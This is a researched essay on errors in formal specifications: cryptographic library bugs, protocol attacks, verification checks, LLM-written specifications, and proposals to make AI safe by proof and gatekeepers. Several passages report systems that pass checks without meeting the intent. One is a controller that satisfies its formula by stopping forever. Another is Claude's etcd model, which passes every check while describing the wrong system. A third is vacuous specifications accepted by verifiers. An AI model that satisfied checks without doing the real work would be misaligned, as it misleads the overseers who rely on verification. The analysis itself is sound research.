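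In 2026 a public dispute broke out over the formal specifications in libcrux, an open-source library developed by Cryspen. The main critic is Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Four were in the formal specifications and proofs, and nine were in unverified code.

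The nine include the fault with the clearest practical effect, in which libcrux silently produced wrong results on certain platforms (Symbolic Software, 2026). Kobeissi reports that this caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another is a counter in hpke-rs that goes back to zero when it overflows, which makes the library reuse a *nonce*, a number that must never repeat under the same key. A proof that doesn't cover this code can't rule out such faults, however good its specification is.

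Three of the other four concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, it computes 3329y/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round this way by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification instead adds 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and is correct only for compression, where the divisor is 3329.

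| Bits (d) | Input | Result under the specification | Result under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* states that the specification is wrong for every input at all five sizes ML-KEM uses. This is true at 1, 4, 5 and 10 bits, but at 11 bits the specification's formula agrees with the correct one on about 69% of inputs.

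The error is still serious, because the one-bit case encodes the message itself. Decryption reads any value from 833 to 2496 as a 1 and everything else as a 0. The specification encodes 0 as 832 and 1 as 2496, so each lies at the edge of its range. ML-KEM adds random noise to these values, so a program that followed the specification would misread many of the bits. Cryspen's program uses the correct formula instead.

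The second error is a missing conversion. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed form and must convert the product back before adding it to ordinary polynomials. The standard requires this conversion in two places during encryption, but the specification includes it in only one. Cryspen's code converts both products and the English comment above the code is also correct, so this is an unusually clear error in translation to the formal specification.

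The third is a false claim, inside a proof, that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. Someone apparently copied it from the one-bit version. It belongs with the proof-tool faults because the software would have rejected the claim if it had checked it.

All three errors survived because of how the project ran its proofs. The proof language, F*, lets developers *admit* a statement, or accept it without proof. According to Symbolic Software, the default settings admitted the modules that would have exposed the errors, while the documentation listed those modules as fully verified. No automatic process ever turned on full checking for the module with the false statement.

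An attempt to prove that the code matches the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake, because the two give different results. The post is therefore wrong to argue that complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against a wrong definition. These ML-KEM errors are examples of a wrong specification without a finished proof, so no proof had certified faulty code.

The developers' reply came earlier, on 12 February 2026, so it doesn't address the specification errors. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He took the blame for one of the faults in unverified code, a fallback that his test machines had never run. He also stressed that libcrux is a pre-release library, only parts of it have proofs, and every change must pass verification again before the project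 accepts it. The last point seems to conflict with the build settings that Symbolic Software describes.

Cryspen later issued advisories about several faults in the unverified code. A copy held by GCVE, a vulnerability database, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling a reporter that "we did not do great with these advisories". These concessions are about how Cryspen disclosed the faults, not the ML-KEM specification.

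Firefox and Linux both use code from HACL*, an older library. Its developers wrote about 245,000 lines of verified source, from which software generates the 135,000 lines that run. Bhargavan reports that in nine years they twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs as a result. The original code had presumably passed verification while doing the wrong thing, so these errors illustrate the danger better than the ML-KEM errors do, although Bhargavan doesn't describe them. Faults were more common in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C code that accompany the library.

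Kobeissi has also examined hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F* for verification. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) constructed five programs that pass their tests and translate without a warning, though each has a security gap the tests miss. In some cases, the translated program behaves differently from the original, so a proof about one doesn't apply to the other. Kobeissi wrote these programs to demonstrate the weakness, so they are evidence that hax can mislead its users, but not that it has done so in released software.

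### Proofs that left out part of the world

Protected Wi-Fi networks use an exchange of four messages, the *four-way handshake*, to set up a fresh encryption key. Researchers published a security proof for it in 2005. As Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, recounts, nobody had found a weakness in the handshake in the 14 years of its existence. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced an attack:

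1. The client receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its packets.
2. The attacker blocks the client's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The client installs the same key a second time and starts the numbering again.
4. New packets go out under numbers that the client has already used with that key.

The packet number is used as a nonce. Two packets with the same key and number are effectively encrypted with the same stream of bits, so an attacker who knows the contents of one can work out the other.

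Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains how the KRACK attack on WPA2 got past a formal proof of the handshake. The attack never reveals the key, so the handshake still has the properties that researchers proved. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, assuming that nonces don't repeat, but nobody had proved the handshake and the encryption secure together. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* similarly notes that only portions of the protocol had a formal proof.

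The encryption proof relied on a false assumption about its environment, which included the handshake, because the handshake allowed nonces to repeat. The handshake proof's problem looks more like a specification that was too weak for its purpose, since the proof established that the key was secret when people wanted their traffic to be private. A later proof does cover nonce reuse, and its model reproduces the attack when the countermeasures are left out. That work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent working out what the Wi-Fi standard meant.

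The Needham–Schroeder protocol failed because of an assumption about people. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published it in 1978 as a way for two computers to confirm each other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can read it. The core of the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob.
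2. Bob returns her number along with one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends Bob's number back, encrypted for Bob.

Only Alice could have read the second message, so Bob concludes that he is talking to her. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol in a formal logic of belief and derived that Alice and Bob would each believe that the two numbers were secrets they shared.

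In 1995, Gavin Lowe published an attack that begins when Alice contacts Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Only Alice can read Bob's answer, so Mallory forwards it to her. Alice thinks the answer came from Mallory and sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Mallory. Mallory then passes the number to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice. Lowe fixed this by including Bob's name in the second message. Alice would be expecting Mallory's name, so she would stop.

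Lowe's attack exposed a false assumption about the environment, not a logical mistake in the 1989 derivation. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had written that their logic did not deal with untrustworthy participants. Assuming that all participants were trustworthy may have been reasonable for a closed network of colleagues, but the assumption became false once strangers could join. It was also easy to miss, because nothing in the protocol indicates that Alice must never contact a dishonest user.

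### A landing accident, a forklift and some AI agents

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw overran the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. Van Lamsweerde uses the accident as an example. The braking logic met its written requirement, though the case involved no formal proof.

To keep the ground spoilers, the wing panels that press a landed plane onto its wheels, from opening in flight, the plane's software let them open only when both main landing-gear legs carried enough weight or the wheels were spinning fast enough. Reverse thrust required weight on both legs. The crew expected a crosswind and landed with the plane tilted, so the left leg touched down about nine seconds after the right. Because the runway was wet, the wheels slid at first without spinning fast enough. For those nine seconds, the plane was on the runway but did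 not meet the software's conditions for having landed.

The engineers had good reason to prevent spoilers and reverse thrust from operating in the air, but they made a false environment assumption, that a plane on the ground would soon meet at least one of the conditions. The Polish investigators blamed the accident mainly on decisions by the crew, who landed fast and with a tailwind, and treated the design of the braking system as a contributing factor.

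Maoz and Ringert's Lego forklift is a closer match to a verified system, because synthesis guaranteed that its controller satisfied the formula. One controller had a faulty specification, which it could satisfy by stopping permanently instead of making deliveries. Another stopped after a false station reading because it relied on a false assumption about its environment. Both failures involved a laboratory toy, so they show how a verified robot can fail but not how often commercial ones do.

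For AI agents, the Cedar rules that Mondl and colleagues produced are a partial example of a verified system with a wrong specification. The rules passed their automatic checks even though they departed from the written policy, but nobody had proved that they matched the policy, so the checks did not certify anything false.

Language models can also produce a specification of the wrong system. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of etcd, a widely used database for coordinating servers. Etcd uses an algorithm called Raft, and Claude's model was essentially the one in the appendix to the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. A proof about such a model might be correct without showing whether etcd works.

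### Do verified systems have fewer faults?

A list of failures makes verification look worse than it is. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in how the three verified systems implemented their distributed protocols, the most difficult part of the design, and found none. In a year of bug reports for four mature, unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs among the 555 bugs sampled, with at least one in every system.

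Fonseca and colleagues point out that comparing zero bugs with twelve is unfair. The unverified systems have many more features and users, and the researchers could only use already reported bugs. The result is still good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no bugs in its shim layer.

Verification helps because an error in the program is no longer enough to violate a property that someone tried to prove. The specification or the tool must also contain an error that hides the one in the program. This protection is weaker if the same misunderstanding causes both errors. A programmer who misreads a standard may write the misreading into both the specification and the code, and the proof will then succeed. The two HACL* errors that forced changes to the code may have arisen this way.

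Compiler testing supports the same conclusion. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and three colleagues fed randomly generated programs to 11 C compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues report that 11 of these were in CompCert, whose translation from C to machine code has a formal proof. The total understates CompCert's advantage because its optimisation stages, which the proof covers, had none of the errors that the testers found in the same stages of every other compiler, even after about six years of computer time.

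Two of the CompCert bugs came from an incomplete model of a processor. The formal description of the PowerPC chip left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce invalid instructions, which the assembler rejected. The proof was correct for a PowerPC chip without that limit, so this is another false assumption about the environment.

Proofs also now cover much more software. Tolmach and Klaus note that a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, covers about 8,700 lines of C and took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

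These properties are relatively hard to get wrong because almost everyone wants them, whatever the program is for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says each one requires a program to finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to 239 chosen starting points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a formal model of the processor and operating system. But a program can satisfy the property and still give wrong answers. If Cryspen had put the wrong ML-KEM formula in its code, the messages would have become unreadable without a crash.

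Proving something more ambitious takes a longer specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that Signal's code keeps important security guarantees, including the secrecy of past messages if someone later steals a key. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust.

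The proofs apply to the machine code that runs, so they don't depend on the steps between the verified source and the finished program, one of the places where HACL* and CompCert had faults. An error in the 26,000 trusted lines could still affect every proof that relies on the faulty lines.

### Why the cases give no error rate

Specification or proof errors made up two of the 16 bugs in one list and four of the 13 in another, but these fractions depend on where the investigators looked and are not general rates. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and acknowledge that they may have missed faults elsewhere. Kobeissi's list grew as he revised his paper and examined more of the library.

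The share of bugs that lie in specifications is also a different quantity from the share of specifications that contain a bug. Estimating the second share would require choosing verified systems at random and examining each specification equally thoroughly. Nobody did this for the cases above. Fonseca and colleagues counted a faulty specification in two of the three distributed systems. Even if the three had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 9% to 99%. If IronFleet's developers are right that the problem reported in their specification was not a bug, the count drops to one and the interval would run from 1% to 91%.

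Selection can bias the estimate in either direction. Errors can seem more common than they are because people write about surprising failures of verified systems, and critics look hardest at projects they already distrust. Errors can also seem rarer than they are because many have no visible effect. IronFleet's servers handled duplicates correctly and libcrux's code used the right formula, so users had no reason to complain. People find such errors only by reading the specification closely or trying to complete a proof, and few do either for a system that seems to work.

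The HACL* figure of two specification errors in nine years is the nearest thing to a long-term record. But it comes from one of the developers, covers only the errors they discovered, and doesn't include the number of specifications in the library. HACL* also translates published algorithms that many other programs implement, so its developers can test their results against known answers, which don't exist for a rule about when a robot may approach a person.

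## How can specification errors be detected?

Engineers checking a formal rule about when a robot may approach a person have no known correct version to compare it with. Software can search for logical faults in the formula, people can judge whether particular behaviours are acceptable, and a program can compare several translations of the same requirement. These checks catch different errors, so a formula that passes one can easily fail another.

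### Checks on the formula and a model

The easiest check is for *satisfiability*, which means that at least one trace satisfies the formula. Software turns the formula into an automaton and searches for a run that the automaton accepts. If there is none, the formula contradicts itself and no design can satisfy it. The same search on the formula's negation detects a formula that every trace satisfies and that therefore requires nothing. Satisfiability checking would catch ¬r U (r ∧ G ¬r), one researcher's contradictory attempt at "red is on in exactly one state", but not p → s, the warehouse formula without its "always".

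Engineers can check several requirements for consistency by joining them with "and" and running the same search. Suppose a second warehouse rule requires the robot to keep moving while the fire alarm sounds, so that it doesn't block an exit. If a means "the alarm is sounding", the two rules are G(p → s) and G(a → ¬s). They pass the consistency check because both are true on any run in which the alarm never sounds while someone is in the aisle. A realizability check rejects them because the alarm could sound while someone is there, and the robot would then have to stop and move at the same time.

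The realizability check also rejects G(p → (s U ¬p)), because no controller can satisfy it if a person never leaves the aisle. But the check can't detect a formula that is too weak. A controller that satisfies a formula also satisfies every weaker one, so leaving out a requirement only makes the specification easier to realize.

Vacuity checking can expose some weak formulas. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, describes it as a step that traditionally follows a successful model check and uses both the design and the specification. Most algorithms change part of the formula and observe the effect, according to *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, by Ben-David and Kupferman. For example, G(p → s) requires the robot to stop whenever a person enters the aisle. The software can replace s with "false" and check the model against the result, G ¬p. If the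 model passes again, nobody ever enters the aisle in the model, so the first pass was no evidence that the robot stops for people.

In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the modelled environment. This figure comes from one group's work on hardware and is not a general error rate, but it shows that a check requiring little effort can find many problems. Ben-David and Kupferman note that users value many vacuity results but find others meaningless. For example, if a locked gate keeps people out of the aisle while the robot runs, G ¬p is true and the vacuity warning reveals no error.

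Vacuity checking can also catch the missing "always", depending on how runs in the model start. If every run starts with an empty aisle, p → s still passes after the software replaces s with "false", and the engineer gets a warning. If some runs start with a person in the aisle and a stopped robot, the engineer gets no warning.

Engineers can also introduce a small fault into the design, rather than the formula, and run the verification again. If the faulty design still passes, no requirement covers the part they changed. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's check for duplicate requests by hand, and the program still passed verification.

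### Testing specifications on right and wrong outputs

Researchers now use deliberate faults to test specifications written by language models. A specification for an ordinary program function usually has a *precondition*, which describes the inputs the function must handle, and a *postcondition*, which describes the output it must give. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model's specification for this function had two errors. The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it allowed "a" to become "Q". The precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. A verifier accepted the specification because the function satisfies it.

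An earlier measure, the completeness rate, is the fraction of a function's faulty versions that fail verification. With 33 faulty versions of this function, an exact postcondition scored 0.94, the model's specification 0.36 and an empty specification 0.09. These scores rank the specifications correctly but don't show what to repair. Removing the bad precondition from the model's specification fixed one of its two faults but raised its score only to 0.39.

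Misu and colleagues calculate four scores, two for the precondition and two for the postcondition. They run a trusted version of the function on five inputs and record the outputs. A good postcondition accepts these outputs and rejects altered ones, such as numbers that are one or two too high. A good precondition accepts the five inputs and rejects others that make the function fail. A case counts only if the verifier can prove that the specification accepts it or prove that the specification rejects it.

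The study started with 14,936 specifications that had already passed a verifier, about 95% of them from language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition at all. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Specifications were more often too weak than too strong, since 65.2% met the threshold for right outputs but only 40.1% met the one for wrong outputs.

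Houdini, an older tool, starts with a large stock of template conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted its specifications for 94% of the tasks, more than for any language model, but Houdini produced a specification that passed both tests for only 2% of the tasks. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini keeps contradictory ones. In 91% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the function satisfied the specification vacuously.

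The four scores also help coding agents revise their work. With access to them, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote specifications that passed both tests for 75% of tasks on one benchmark, up from 60%, and for 41% on a harder one, up from 25%. Claude Code and a third agent gained between 3 and 10 percentage points, and only one of those four gains was statistically significant. But stronger specifications are harder to prove. On the harder benchmark, the share of tasks for which Claude Code produced a verified specification fell from 68% to 45%.

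Two raters with seven years of Java experience judged 100 of the specifications, and the combined pass/fail result from both tests matched their verdict on 67. The completeness rate, an older measure, could score 55 of the specifications, and on those it tracked the raters' view of completeness more closely. A more basic limitation is that the right outputs come from an existing program, so the scores measure whether a specification describes what the program does. If the program reflects a misreading of the requirement, a specification with the same misreading gets full marks.

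A correct specification can also fail a test because the prover can't find a proof. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six language models write specifications for 164 short programming problems in Rocq, a proof assistant. For each problem, they used hundreds of correct outputs and ten incorrect ones from deliberately broken programs. A language model then had to prove that the specification accepted each correct output. Specifications from the best-performing model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems, or 28%.

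This low score mainly reflects the model's limited ability to write proofs. When the same model tried to prove the right outputs for specifications that experts had written and reviewed, it succeeded on only 50 problems, or 30%. Yang and colleagues stress that a successful proof is reliable evidence, while a failed attempt is ambiguous. The wrong outputs eliminated none of the specifications that had passed on the right ones. Those specifications may have been precise, as the researchers suggest. But weak specifications were hard to catch, because a wrong output counted against a specification only if the model identified that the specification accepted it and then proved this.

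### Asking people about particular behaviours

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, surveys research on turning informal requirements into checkable specifications, from simple tests to full formal contracts. He considers validation the central bottleneck, because only the user can determine whether a specification is correct. In one of his examples, a user asks to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the result might be 1, 2, 3, 4, or 1, 3, 4 with both 2s removed. The user can choose between these results without being able to read a formula.

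Testing specifications on concrete cases can also catch errors that expert reviewers miss. Reviewers had given the label "strong" to one specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but it didn't require the result to contain all the common elements, so an empty list always satisfied it. Automatic tests with altered outputs revealed this omission. Across the collection, they found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed.

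TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, has a language model write several programs for the same request, then finds inputs on which their outputs differ. It asks the user whether a proposed output for each of these inputs is correct. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answers. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, though the study was small and used benchmark problems.

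Software can also find such questions for temporal formulas, as PICK does. Roy and Huang's program extends traces one step at a time, shortest first, and after each step works out what each of the two candidate formulas still requires of the rest of the trace. It stops when a trace satisfies one formula and violates the other. For a U b and F b, the shortest such trace is one moment with neither a nor b, followed by b. For p → s and G(p → s), it is one moment with an empty aisle, followed by one with a person and a moving robot. If the search runs out of possibilities without finding such a trace, the formulas are equivalent.

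Roy and Huang prove a bound on the error that remains when a formula is tested on random examples. If the formula agrees with a person's verdicts on 300 random traces, then with 95% confidence it disagrees with that person on at most about 1% of such traces. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million verdicts. The bound applies only to traces from the same source as the test traces, so it does not cover a warehouse with different traffic.

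Simulation can show behaviour that nobody predicted. For example, someone who sees a simulated forklift stop permanently in front of its cargo can tell that something is wrong without reading the controller. However, a simulation shows only the situations its designers included.

After deployment, engineers can monitor the environment assumptions as well as the specification. For example, a log of the times between pushes at the zoo turnstile could reveal a worn damper. Other assumptions are harder to monitor. No finite log can refute a liveness assumption such as "the door opens again and again". To check that a camera detects everyone in the aisle, engineers need a second source of evidence, such as a pressure mat.

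### Why voting can select a shared mistake

Human review takes a lot of time, so researchers have tried to replace people's judgement with agreement among a model's own outputs. In the simplest method, a language model writes many specifications for the same requirement, a solver groups the equivalent ones, and the largest group is selected. This works if the correct answer is the most common one, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how it fails when a mistake is more common.

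In one example, a program has to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is no such position. A model wrote 30 specifications. Five were correct, but eight shared an error that allowed −1 for every list. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1 (counting positions from 0), but the wrong specification also accepts −1. Voting selects this wrong specification, and a program that always returned −1 would pass verification.

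Their remedy is to make the model express the requirement in two languages that differ in structure:

1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary logical notation.
2. Software cuts these into fragments and uses the fragments as the vocabulary of two new languages. A solver chooses the cuts so that each of the ten specifications fits both languages but never has the same tree structure in both.
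3. The model translates the requirement afresh, ten times in each language.
4. The software accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

The formula p → q might be built from two pieces in one language, "if p, then …" and q, and from three in the other, "if … then …", p and q. The model therefore can't carry a mistake from one language to the other by repeating the same structure, while a correct understanding should lead to equivalent formulas in both.

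Dai and colleagues tested the method on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted all the reference outputs and rejected a wrong output from every faulty program in the test set. The table gives the share of accepted specifications that were correct, both for the method and for the best of three alternatives for each model: accepting every valid output, voting, and translating into English and back.

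| Model | HumanEval+: best alternative | HumanEval+: paired languages | LiveCodeBench: best alternative | LiveCodeBench: paired languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36% | 44% | 26% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning off | 59% | 68% | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning on | 71% | 69% | 58% | 64% |

The paper reports relative gains, averaged over the three models, of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, or about 5 and 14 percentage points. Much of the improvement comes from GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest of the three, whose share nearly doubled on LiveCodeBench. With reasoning on, Qwen gained much less, and on HumanEval+ it did slightly worse than with the round trip through English.

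The paired languages gave an accepted specification for only 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. But the model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39.2% and 13.0% of the tasks, so voting must have accepted wrong ones for many of the others. For verification, rejecting a task is usually better than accepting a wrong specification, since someone can still write the correct one by hand.

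Pairs of wrong specifications had the same meaning less often across the two languages than within one. On HumanEval+, the proportion fell from 25.2% within one language to 21.9% across the two, and on LiveCodeBench it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Between 31% and 56% of the specifications the method accepted were still wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. In most of these cases, none of the initial attempts had been correct. Both languages take their vocabulary from those attempts, so both can contain the same misunderstanding.

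Disagreement between the languages can also reveal a gap in the informal description. For example, one problem is to decide whether a word contains a second word or any rotation of it, and the description doesn't cover an empty second word. Of 22 valid specifications that the model wrote directly, 13 required the answer "yes" in that case, so voting would have chosen "yes". With the paired languages, all ten specifications in one required "yes", but eight of ten in the other required "no". Since the description doesn't determine the answer, the disagreement is useful because it shows what to ask the user.

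### Translating back into English and declining to answer

Developers can also check a formula by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original instruction. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines this with repeated sampling. One language model describes the formula in English, and another rates how well the description matches the instruction. Separately, the system translates the instruction five times and measures how many of the resulting formulas are equivalent.

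The translator, GPT-5.2 with twenty examples in its prompt, produced STL formulas that differed from the reference for 42% to 55% of the instructions, depending on difficulty. Some of these differences are probably not real errors, because 114 instructions in the benchmark appear with conflicting reference formulas.

When one right and one wrong STL translation were picked at random, back-translation gave the wrong one the more suspicious score 63% of the time, repeated sampling 66%, and the average of the two scores 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The combined score reached 92% for a logic of spatial relations, where a specially trained translator made fewer errors. On the STL test, agreement between repeated translations was weak evidence that they were right, because 37.5% of the translations that agreed were still wrong.

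Back-translation also has trouble with errors that don't show up in ordinary English. The formula G(p → (s U ¬p)) translates back to "whenever a person is in the aisle, the robot stays stopped until the aisle is clear". That is almost exactly the original sentence, but the formula is too strong because it also requires the aisle to clear eventually. The error would show only if the description included that requirement.

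Wang and colleagues use these scores to decide when the system should decline to give a formula. Their method is based on *conformal prediction*, which uses examples with known answers to limit the error rate on new cases. Developers score translations they know to be correct or incorrect, then accept scores up to the loosest threshold that keeps wrong acceptances within a chosen limit. With 200 examples and a limit of 10%, the rule allows 19 wrong acceptances. If new instructions resemble the examples, the system will accept a wrong formula for at most 10% of them on average.

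The 10% budget is a share of all instructions, including those the system declines. Under it, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL instructions. If the whole budget were used up, about 29% of the accepted instructions would have wrong formulas. On the LTL instructions, where the translator was wrong more than half the time, the system could not meet the budget and declined everything.

The guarantee also weakens when new instructions differ from those used to set the threshold. In one test, the researchers set the threshold using the most complex STL instructions and applied it to moderately complex ones. The rate of wrong acceptances rose to 15.1%, and a filter for unfamiliar instructions did not reduce it. Instructions that differ more are easier to filter out, but the filter also removes some that would have been translated correctly.

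Another system, *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), builds the formula through a series of questions and estimates the uncertainty at each one. If the first language model's uncertainty is too high, the system passes the question to a second model and then, if necessary, to the user. This lets it get help with a single step instead of rejecting the whole formula. The user doesn't have to check every step, but never gets to correct a mistake if the models' estimated uncertainty is low.

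### The aisle formulas under each check

The table applies some of these checks to two wrong formulas for the warehouse robot and to the right formula with a faulty camera. In the third column, p is supposed to mean that a person is in the aisle, but the camera doesn't detect children.

| Check | p → s | G(p → (s U ¬p)) | G(p → s) with a camera that misses children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | misses the error | misses the error | misses the error |
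| Realizability, if people may stay forever | misses the error | finds the error | misses the error |
| Vacuity, if every run in the model starts with an empty aisle and people always leave | finds the error | misses the error | misses the error |
| A person judges a trace in which someone enters later and the robot drives on | finds the error | misses the error | misses the error |
| A person judges a trace in which someone stays forever and the robot stays stopped | misses the error | finds the error | misses the error |

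Each wrong formula fails a check that the other passes, so engineers need several checks even for one short sentence. No check on the formula can find the fault in the camera, because the formula is right. Engineers also have to test what makes p true, for instance by putting a child-sized dummy in a real aisle.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but not that a formula matches what someone meant, because nobody has written down the set of intended traces. If a person rejects a trace that the formula allows, they have found an error, but agreeing with the formula on every trace they see doesn't prove that it is correct. Writing the intention down as a second formula doesn't solve the problem, because that formula could also be wrong.

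Checks that start from the text of a requirement also miss what the text omits. A hundred language models could all translate the warehouse sentence as G(p → s), and translate it back perfectly, without producing a rule about someone just beyond the end of the aisle. The person who wrote the sentence might not notice the omission either, unless one of the example traces included someone there.

*Hazard analysis* can help because it starts from possible harm instead of the text. Analysts begin with an event such as a collision and work backwards to the conditions that could cause it. The robot might leave the aisle too fast, a shelf might hide someone at the corner, or the floor might be too slippery for the brakes. Analysts may need to add a requirement for any condition that the existing ones don't cover. Hong and colleagues used an automated version of this method when writing the policy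 for their medical agent. The method depends on knowing how accidents happen, so it works best with people who know the workplace. It can still miss a hazard none of them has thought of.

Data from real use can reveal such hazards, though sometimes only after an accident, as with the Airbus at Warsaw. Near misses can reveal them without an accident. When a worker presses the emergency stop although the robot has violated no formula, the worker may have found a trace that the specification should have forbidden. Engineers can learn from the near miss only if the log records more than the propositions in the formula. If it records only p and s, a near miss at the end of the aisle looks the same as an ordinary run through an empty one.

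## What do specification errors mean for proposals to make AI safe by proof?

Some researchers want to extend formal proof from robots and cryptographic libraries to AI systems that may become more capable than people. Under their proposals, such a system could act only after a computer has checked a proof that the action is safe. The proof would show that the action meets a formal specification, so an error in translating the safety requirements into that specification could allow a harmful action with a valid proof.

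### Two proposals and a government programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* uses the world model to check the system or its outputs against the specification. The result may be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it does. The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs have no effect until the verifier approves them.

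The paper ranks ways to obtain a specification by how much safety each would give if it worked. The last column of the table adds one way each could go wrong.

| Level | Source of the specification | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | Nothing rules out any behaviour |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions | The judges overlook a hazard |
| 2 | A black-box AI system interprets ordinary language | The AI system misreads the text |
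| 3 | People write formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | A hazard lies outside those properties |
| 4 | People write the logic, and neural networks decide when human concepts apply | A network fails to recognise a person |
| 5 | AI writes the parts, and people audit all of them | The auditors approve a faulty part |
| 6 | People write formulas for comprehensive properties, with much effort | A long formula contains an ordinary mistake, such as a missing "always" |
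| 7 | A formula encodes everything people might want, in every context | People don't know or don't agree on what they want |

The ranking assumes that each specification is correct, so it doesn't show which level to choose. A level 6 specification with a mistake may protect people less than a correct level 3 specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They want powerful hardware to run only *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. They would extend this to physical actions through *provable contracts*, where secure hardware in a machine such as a drone or a DNA synthesizer checks a formal rule before letting the machine act.

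Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They expect AI to do most of this but want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Their central argument is that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. If the hardware behaves as its designers assume, the proof rules out anything the specification forbids, but not harm that the specification allows.

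The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a program that checks its outputs. The programme has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were gaining the same abilities faster than he had expected.

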